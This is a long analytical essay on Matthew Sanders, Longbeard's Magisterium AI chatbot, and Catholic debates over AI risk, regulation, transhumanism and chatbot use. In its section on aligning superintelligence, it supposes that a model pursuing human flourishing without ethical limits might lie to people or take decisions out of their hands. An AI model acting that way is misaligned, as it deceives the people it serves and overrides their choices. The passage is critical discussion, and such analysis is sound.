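Labenz asked Sanders about Francis's warning that AI might threaten human survival. Sanders thought Francis probably meant the collapse of civilization rather than human extinction, though he considered extinction possible too. *Antiqua et Nova* is more explicit. It reports some researchers' fear that AI could threaten "humanity itself" and says the danger "demands serious attention" (paragraph 101), but it calls misuse by malicious people the more pressing concern (paragraph 102).

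In London, Sanders said that, according to surveys, the average AI engineer puts the chance of civilizational destruction at roughly 40%. He named no survey, and the figure was twice the 20% he had attributed to Elon Musk in the interview. He compared AI to a bridge with a 40% chance of collapse, which nobody would drive across. But in November 2026 he called moving ahead with the technology "absolutely worth the risk" (Clarke, 2026, *The Catholic tech leader facing the brave new A.I. world*).

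The two positions are hard to reconcile if the danger is anywhere near 40%. Sanders may never have accepted the engineers' figure. He also believes that nobody can stop the race to build AI, which could be a reason for Catholics to take part and try to influence it. But a race isn't worth the risk just because it will go ahead anyway.

Sanders said in the interview that the pope should keep advising a slowdown but shouldn't spend his time campaigning for a "hopeless cause." Fr Philip Larrey, the Longbeard adviser, had signed a public call to slow down. Sanders thinks a slowdown can't work while the United States and China are competing. In London, he described their rivalry as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side keeps racing because it expects the other to speed up if it stops.

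However, a prisoner's dilemma is a poor argument against campaigning, because both sides would do better under an agreement that each could verify, and people can campaign for one. Sanders mentioned the Church's concern about nuclear weapons, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed several arms-control treaties while they were rivals. Limits on AI may be harder to verify than limits on missiles, which would be a better reason for his pessimism, but he didn't give it.

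The dicasteries don't call for a general pause either. They want regulation that holds companies and other organizations accountable for their use of AI (paragraph 46), and they repeat Francis's call to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons (paragraph 100). Daniels says Leo's encyclical also asks citizens to support regulation that advances human dignity.

Sanders accepts that some regulation may be needed, but he would be "very wary" of detailed proposals from Church leaders, who he thinks are still struggling to understand the technology. He wants the Vatican to hear more from people who build AI, because he thinks fear of disruption sometimes biases its other advisers. Builders probably do know things theologians don't, but they have biases too, and Sanders is himself a builder who is occasionally asked to explain AI at the Vatican.

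"We do not need to wait for regulators", Sanders told the National Catholic Register in response to the encyclical. "We need to build our own." A Catholic AI system would give Catholics another option and Longbeard more customers, but it would not stop another company from releasing a dangerous model, as regulation is meant to do.

### Human enhancement

Sanders is closest to the Vatican on transhumanism. He approves of technology that restores what somebody has lost, such as a robotic arm after an accident or a device that helps heal a damaged brain. He objects to merging with machines to become smarter. His example was the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, who, by Sanders's account, favours waiting to have a child until brain implants are good enough to enhance the child.

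In a footnote to paragraph 9, the dicasteries reject transhumanism because it treats the body as an obstacle rather than as part of the person. Leo also warns that trying to optimize humanity would leave vulnerable people behind, according to the National Catholic Register. He presents weakness as a way for people to open themselves to God's grace. Sanders made much the same argument in London, where he called human limits "the cracks through which grace enters."

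Sanders and Vatican teaching differ mostly in tone. Sanders described transhumanism as a modern form of Gnosticism, an ancient heresy that despised the body. Fr Michael Baggot, another Longbeard adviser, reads Pope Leo as acknowledging that transhumanists sometimes have noble aims but settle for too little.

The exact line between treatment and enhancement is harder to draw. A vaccine, for instance, gives a healthy person protection they never had. Labenz said he couldn't see a clear line between curing every disease and transhumanism, and Sanders replied that "it all comes down to intention." Intention can't be the whole test for a Catholic, because *Antiqua et Nova* says in paragraph 41 that the means matter as well as the ends. But it doesn't draw the line for particular technologies either.

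### Can flourishing replace ethics?

Sanders thinks artificial superintelligence is probably inevitable. To align it, or make it act as people would want, he proposes training it to promote human flourishing instead of giving it an ethical code. Researchers would first work out what people need to live well and check this against data. They would then build tests based on their findings and train the model to reject any action that would harm flourishing.

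He prefers this because nobody can agree on whose ethics to use. In a project with the Humanity 2.0 Foundation, he says, people found it much easier to agree on what they needed than on values. His examples were having a mother and father in one's life and having access to good education, and he called such things "common sense."

This idea has some merit. People with very different moral views agree that hunger, illness and loneliness are bad, and an AI that reliably helped reduce them would do a great deal of good. A positive goal may also guide a model in situations that a list of prohibitions doesn't cover.

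But people agree on these needs only while they are described vaguely. Most people would say it is good for a child to have a loving mother and father. They disagree about whether two mothers would do as well, or whether unhappy parents should stay married. They also rank needs differently. Sanders would put feeding the hungry before building a Mars colony, and many people would agree, but that ranking is a judgment about what matters most, which can't be settled by surveying needs.

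In his account of Ephrem, Sanders imagines a secular model's output saying that suffering is meaningless and that people should eliminate it at all costs. Ephrem would step in with the Catholic teaching that suffering can be redemptive. The two systems would give conflicting answers about what a good life includes, and a focus on flourishing was supposed to avoid that conflict.

Even with a correct account of flourishing, a model would need limits on how it may promote it. Otherwise, it might lie to people or take decisions out of their hands to make them happier. Those limits require ethical principles such as honesty or respect for freedom. People also disagree about whose flourishing counts. In paragraph 34, the dicasteries include unborn children among those with full human dignity, a view that many people who agree with Sanders about education would reject.

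Flourishing is therefore better understood as part of an ethical view than as a substitute for one. Catholic teaching generally treats it that way. The dicasteries want AI to serve people's integral development, but in paragraph 42 they make human dignity the main criterion for judging new technologies. They also warn in paragraph 112 that people may forget the parts of life they can't measure, which is a danger for a plan that relies on data and tests. If Umbrello reads the encyclical correctly, Leo would also ask Sanders who gets to define flourishing. Sanders would like the pope to lead on this, which makes sense for Catholics but won't settle the question for anyone else.

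### What Sanders asks of Catholics and the Vatican

In his Toronto commentary, Sanders names three everyday risks of AI besides the loss of work. People may lose the desire for real friendships, give up their attention to platforms that exploit their weaknesses, or stop thinking for themselves. He follows Leo closely and recommends the pope's "digital sobriety." The first risk, he warns, comes from systems that are always available and always agreeable. Longbeard's Ephrem is meant to run in people's homes with access to their calendars, emails and health records, so the company will have to take care that it doesn't become such a system.

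In November 2026, he gave Shiner a different list, this one of the main problems that AI poses for the Church: the false affection of AI models, dependence on systems whose built-in worldview may differ from the Church's, and forgery. All three have parallels in *Antiqua et Nova*, which discusses simulated relationships in paragraph 63, the worldviews that developers build into technology in paragraph 41, and deepfakes in paragraphs 87 and 88.

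Sanders doesn't think these dangers justify avoiding AI. He told Shiner that it could be "one of the greatest vehicles for evangelization in history", and that banning it would only push people towards private accounts that nobody in the Church can see. The dicasteries are more reserved. They acknowledge in paragraph 85 that AI could help people by directing them to sound sources, but they warn in paragraphs 104 and 105 against turning to it for meaning that only God can give.

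His most concrete request is for the Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence to help create a Catholic benchmark for AI models. The commission's members come from the dicasteries for Doctrine, Culture and Education, Communication, and Integral Human Development, and from the pontifical academies for Life, Sciences, and Social Sciences. Sanders argues that the commission could draw on Catholic scholars and universities around the world and produce a better test than any single institution could.

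Longbeard would have a lot to gain from the proposal, because faithfulness to Church teaching is its main selling point and a high score on a Vatican test would be the closest it has come to official approval. But Magisterium AI would also face a test that Longbeard didn't write, and a poor result would be embarrassing. The proposal is a good idea as long as Longbeard doesn't see the questions in advance and has no part in choosing them or marking the answers.

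The commission would also have to decide how to score questions that the Church hasn't settled. If it accepted only one answer about women deacons, for example, developers might train their models to present an open question as closed. A good benchmark would credit models for explaining what the Church has taught and what it is still discussing.

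## Should Catholics learn their faith from a chatbot?

Some critics of Magisterium AI worry less about wrong answers than about how learning the faith from a machine affects people. Sanders has replied in writing to two of them, Lily Abadal and Marc Barnes. Abadal published *Beware of Catholic AI* in Public Discourse, an American online journal, on 11 November 2025. A few weeks later, Barnes, who edits a Catholic magazine, went further in New Polity's *Delete Magisterium AI* and told Sanders to shut the product down.

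### Errors and human teachers

Abadal's first objection is that a language model produces statistically likely text, whether or not it is true, so it will sometimes be wrong however good its library is. When she asked Magisterium AI whether it could give false answers, the reply was yes. She says anyone who wants reliable Church teaching should open the Catechism.

Sanders (2025), in *In Defense of Catholic AI*, answered her the next day in a letter to the *Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies*, which received, accepted and published it on the same date. He says that Abadal holds the machine to a standard no human teacher could meet, since priests and parents also explain the Trinity badly, and that somebody has to explain the Catechism to people who find it hard. These points are fair, but he also claims, without citing a test, that Magisterium AI's fidelity to Church teaching "far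 exceeds the average layperson" and even many clergy. This is easy to believe about laypeople, at least if the task is recalling what documents say, but much less obvious about priests.

A chatbot that gets the Trinity wrong can also mislead more people than a catechism teacher with one class. Longbeard can correct an error for everyone at once, as it did with the answer about women priests. But somebody has to notice the error first, and Abadal warns of automation bias, people's tendency to trust an answer because a machine produced it. She thinks citations to Church documents make a chatbot's advice look more authoritative than it is.

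### The secular alternative

Sanders's main defence is that, for most people online, the alternative to Magisterium AI is a secular chatbot, not a conversation with a priest. His letter gives no data and cites only Abadal's essay.

Other evidence partly supports him. General chatbots gave Catholic marriage teaching low marks when Bierzyński asked for their personal views, so someone who asks one for moral advice may well get a secular answer. But a secular chatbot can explain Church teaching competently. Ang found ChatGPT's answer on the death penalty comparable to Magisterium AI's, though he preferred Magisterium AI on his other two questions. Search engines supplied 35.5% of Magisterium AI's traffic, according to company figures that Ang reproduces. Without it, some of those visitors might have clicked on a Catholic website written by people rather than asked a secular chatbot.

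Sanders also writes as though Abadal wanted Catholics to abandon the whole project, when she asked for "extra caution" and granted that such tools might give "limited and qualified help" with difficult doctrine. A parish could accept everything he says about ChatGPT and still decide not to use Magisterium AI in its catechism classes.

His argument about the shortage of priests and trained catechists is more convincing, though he gives no figures for that either. A Catholic who sees a priest once a month can't bring him every question. The argument would be stronger if such people were known to use the app, but the growing group that Catholic Stand describes is young men in the West. Some users may also have reasons to avoid asking a priest. Brian Patrick Green, a technology ethicist who belongs to a Vatican research group on AI, told The Washington Post that some people feel very uncomfortable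 discussing such questions with another human being, and that some have had bad experiences.

### Judgment and the "off-ramp"

Abadal's other objections would apply even if the chatbot never made a mistake. She is concerned with prudence, the virtue of applying general principles to particular situations, which Thomas Aquinas thought people perfected through memory and experience. When telling the truth could put somebody in danger, for example, a parent of small children has more to consider than a single person does. Abadal thinks people learn to make such decisions through practice, as they learn basketball by shooting, and that someone who takes a quick answer from a phone misses that practice. Critics in The Washington Post similarly complain that AI spoils the "wrestling match of meaning-making."

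Abadal's argument would also apply, to some extent, to priests, since Catholics have always taken hard decisions to them and received answers. A good priest, though, will ask questions back and may know the family. Abadal offers no evidence that people who use chatbots become worse at moral decisions, and the danger surely depends on what they ask. Asking whether to leave a marriage might weaken a person's prudence, but looking up what a council taught would not.

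Sanders shares the worry about secular chatbots, which he says are built to keep people chatting. He calls Magisterium AI an "off-ramp" because it is supposed to answer the question and then direct the user to a parish, the sacraments or a spiritual director.

Magisterium AI does sometimes direct users to the Church in person, as when it sent Labenz to a priest for confession. But there appears to be no published evidence that users go. The key metrics that Ang reproduces from Longbeard's growth report count users, prompts, newsletter subscribers, documents, countries and languages, but none measures contact with a parish.

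One of the figures is at least consistent with Sanders's claim. By 28 April 2025, the chatbot's roughly half a million users had sent 2,059,875 prompts, or about four each, so most of them can't have used it heavily, though a small group could have. The average also doesn't show whether people who left after a few questions went to Mass or switched to ChatGPT.

Longbeard has a financial reason to limit free use but keep subscribers asking questions. The company pays for every answer, so free users cost it more the more they ask, and Barnes says his free trial ran out after ten questions. A subscriber who finds a parish and stops asking questions may also stop paying.

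Fr Michael Baggot, who advises Longbeard, makes a more modest claim than Sanders. In The Catholic Register's *Catholic Church's guidance can be useful for AI* (2026), he said that off-ramping is "always going to be hard" and that the team was "thinking and talking a lot" about it. His own experience is good anecdotal evidence that it can work. Before he became a Catholic, he took his questions to the internet, and he told the 2024 forum covered by USCCB that online resources helped bring him to baptism. But that was before Magisterium AI existed, and one priest's experience isn't enough to establish what usually happens.

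Longbeard could learn a lot by asking new users whether they attend Mass and asking again six months later. It would also need a comparison group, since people who seek out a Catholic chatbot may already be inclined to start attending.

### Is it wrong to talk to a machine?

Barnes objects to chatbots, though not to language models as such, because a chatbot's design leads people to converse with something that cannot converse. He considers this irrational whatever the user believes. He argues that knowing the chatbot is only a machine is no excuse, just as knowing that the Golden Calf was only a statue would not have excused the Israelites who worshipped it.

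To illustrate his point, Barnes asked Magisterium AI, "what does God want from my life?" It replied with bullet points that were general but roughly correct, suggested the Examen, a prayerful review of one's day, and included the line "May you find peace in responding to His loving call." Barnes points out that no person had wished him peace or recommended that he pray.

Sanders responded on Longbeard's blog. According to Catholic Stand, he wrote that users want access to Church teaching, and that they no more want communion with software than a scholar wants communion with a card catalogue. On this view, asking a question in ordinary language is just a more powerful way to search.

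This is a good answer for somebody looking up canon law, but it doesn't explain the wish for peace. Longbeard could remove such lines without losing any doctrine, and Sanders has reason to, since he says he doesn't want the chatbot to sound like a priest.

Barnes would still object, because he thinks no one is answering even when the program avoids "I" and "you". But his comparison with the Golden Calf is weak here, because the Israelites were worshipping, while a person who types a question may not even be conversing. People type questions into search engines every day without thinking that someone is there.

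He has since conceded much of this. In New Polity's *On the Papal Endorsement of Chatbots*, written after Pope Leo's encyclical, he accepts that people can see a chatbot's output as an impersonal rearrangement of human speech and treat it that way, so sending it a query is not always conversation. He calls his failure to say so earlier "a foolish part of my argument." He still wants Catholic chatbots deleted, but his remaining argument is that they tempt people to treat them as persons, and the strength of that temptation depends on the user and the design.

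Paragraph 100 of *Magnifica Humanitas* changed his mind. It says that artificial imitation of advice, empathy or friendship "can be engaging and at times genuinely helpful." People from Longbeard and other Catholic technology companies had repeatedly pointed him to it. Barnes replies that something can be helpful and still bad, like a highway that cuts a city off from its river. He also notes that the French, Italian, Spanish, Portuguese and German versions put this remark in the same sentence as the warning that follows it, that "less discerning users" may imagine a relationship with a real person.

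Barnes is right that the passage comments on chatbots without endorsing them, though it doesn't condemn them either. But developers of Catholic chatbots should take its warning seriously, because the less discerning may include many of the people who most need instruction, such as children and newcomers to the faith.

### Probable answers and absent witnesses

Barnes's second argument is that a chatbot gives even a correct answer only "probably". He compares it to a die, which is still a die even if it always lands on six. But a die that always landed on six would be loaded, and anyone could predict its result. The probabilities describe how the program picks its words, not how certain the doctrine is. Developers can also set a model to always pick the most likely word, which would remove the randomness without making the answers any truer.

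He is more persuasive about Longbeard's warnings not to rely on the chatbot alone. The advice is sound, but it is awkward to attach to a lesson in the faith. The citations help when they lead readers to documents the Church itself has issued.

Barnes's best argument is that Christians have passed on the faith as witnesses since the apostles, each personally committed to what they said. Nobody is committed in that way to an answer from Magisterium AI. Ang notes that Longbeard accepts responsibility for the system, but a company can do that without testifying to a belief.

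Sanders replies that the chatbot has no teaching authority and no soul, and that its name describes the library. He says a law library is not a judge. He thereby concedes that the software is not a witness, and whether that matters depends on how much of an answer is quotation. A pope's words still have an author after a program retrieves them, but the sentences the model writes to connect and summarize them have none. The good wishes Barnes received appear to be the model's own sentences.

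A version that mostly returned quotations with links would therefore meet much of Barnes's objection. He partly allows for such a version, urging Catholic technologists to transform "the very form of Catholic AI" as well as its content.

### Does refusing work better?

Barnes also doubts that a Catholic chatbot would do much good. He observes that Catholics have produced their own newspapers, radio, television and websites, yet churchgoing and baptism have declined in America and Europe. Meanwhile the Church has grown in Asia, South America and above all Africa, where he says these media arrived last.

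This is weak evidence against Catholic media. Barnes allows that they may have slowed the decline, and nobody can tell whether they failed without knowing what would have happened in their absence. He gives no figures on media use in Africa, and he attributes the growth there partly to large families and to missionary schools and hospitals. He also attributes a recent rise in conversions to the assassination of the conservative commentator Charlie Kirk, which he thinks broke the hold of screens on young men, although he says they saw it on a screen.

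Barnes's demand for evidence is still reasonable. Sanders points to the many countries and languages in which people use the chatbot, but Barnes replies that Catholic radio and television had promising numbers too.

Sanders says Catholics have no real choice about AI. "We are already in the water," he said in his London lecture. Barnes notes that Sanders is selling the technology he calls inevitable. Barnes lives in a community where most young people have no smartphone, and he says they don't suffer for it, because they have parties, feast days and friends. People there hear about events by word of mouth or email.

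Barnes's town shows that a group can reject a technology and live well. Its example is less useful to a convert who knows no other Catholics, which is roughly how Sanders remembers his own situation. Barnes would tell Catholics to build the missing community, and they should, but the convert needs an answer before that community exists.

### The pope's message and the debate

The two men also disagree about Pope Leo's message to the Builders AI Forum. In the lecture, Sanders said Leo had reminded builders not to view their work "with suspicion", and he took the message as a "marching order" to build tools like Magisterium AI. Barnes replies that the pope didn't warn against suspicion and in fact asked builders to cultivate moral discernment. He thinks regular suspicion of one's own work is part of being responsible for it. The pope's hope that intelligence will find its meaning in love also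 doesn't imply that Catholics need a chatbot. Barnes has the stronger argument here, because the pope encourages Catholic builders without telling them which product to build.

Barnes wrote a second essay in response to Sanders, and the two debated in person on *Can Catholics Talk to Chatbots?*, an episode of The Faith & AI Project Podcast released on 29 January 2026. The summary in New Polity's *Debate* records no concession from either. Barnes called Catholic chatbots objectively evil, and Sanders argued that the Vatican was open to the creation of "a true artificial intelligence." His argument is an odd defence of something he compares to a card catalogue, and *Antiqua et Nova* gives it little support.

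Barnes's side has since begun to organize. New Polity speaks of an "anti-chatbot alliance" and is planning a Pittsburgh conference with support from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about the dangers of AI.

### What would theologians allow?

Most of the clergy and scholars quoted in the press would let Catholics use AI to look things up. In Religion News Service's *Silicon Valley bishop, two Catholic AI experts weigh in on AI evangelization* (2024), Bishop Oscar Cantú of San Jose called it a good tool for research but said a person of faith must judge the credibility and authority of each source. Zagano's (2025) complaint about women deacons shows why that matters. Even so, she found that the chatbot gave "unvarnished Catholic teaching" on subjects such as COVID-19 vaccination and called it a good start.

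They are much warier of personal advice. The philosopher Chad Engelland said in National Catholic Register's *Chatting With AI 'Saints'* that an AI fed Catholic sources would be better than a general one, but that people who want wisdom should go to a priest or a thoughtful friend. Baggot, who is involved in the project, similarly told On Point that Magisterium AI should give people information and send them to a real, "sometimes disappointing" community. He added that priests gain from these encounters too, because hearing a good confession makes him humbler.

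People at a Calgary symposium also feared that Catholics would ask a chatbot to compose their prayers instead of speaking to God themselves. Baggot agreed that this was a danger, though he pointed out that people could already read about the spiritual life instead of living it.

Longbeard has tested these limits with Saint Chat, a feature it planned to launch in September 2025 with avatars of 20 saints, popes and Church doctors. In a demonstration, the avatar of Thomas Aquinas began its answer with "My child". Steven Umbrello, the philosopher who praised Leo's encyclical, could accept such a tool as a study aid that gives students referenced quotations and summarizes disputed questions. He would object if it impersonated a saint's living voice, invented advice or took the place of prayer. Unlike a saint, he said, a server cannot intercede. Umbrello is managing director of the institute whose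 journal published Sanders's reply to Abadal.

Sanders said his team had argued over whether to build Saint Chat, and he admitted that Catholic AI carries "a real risk of leading people astray." But the team thought it would be "a lot of fun." Catholics were also already talking to imitation saints on secular sites, and Sanders expected another Catholic company to build a similar chatbot if Longbeard didn't. A Catholic version may well misquote Augustine less often than the secular ones. But Saint Chat invites people to address a program as though it were a particular person, which makes it much harder for Sanders to say that his users are only consulting a catalogue.
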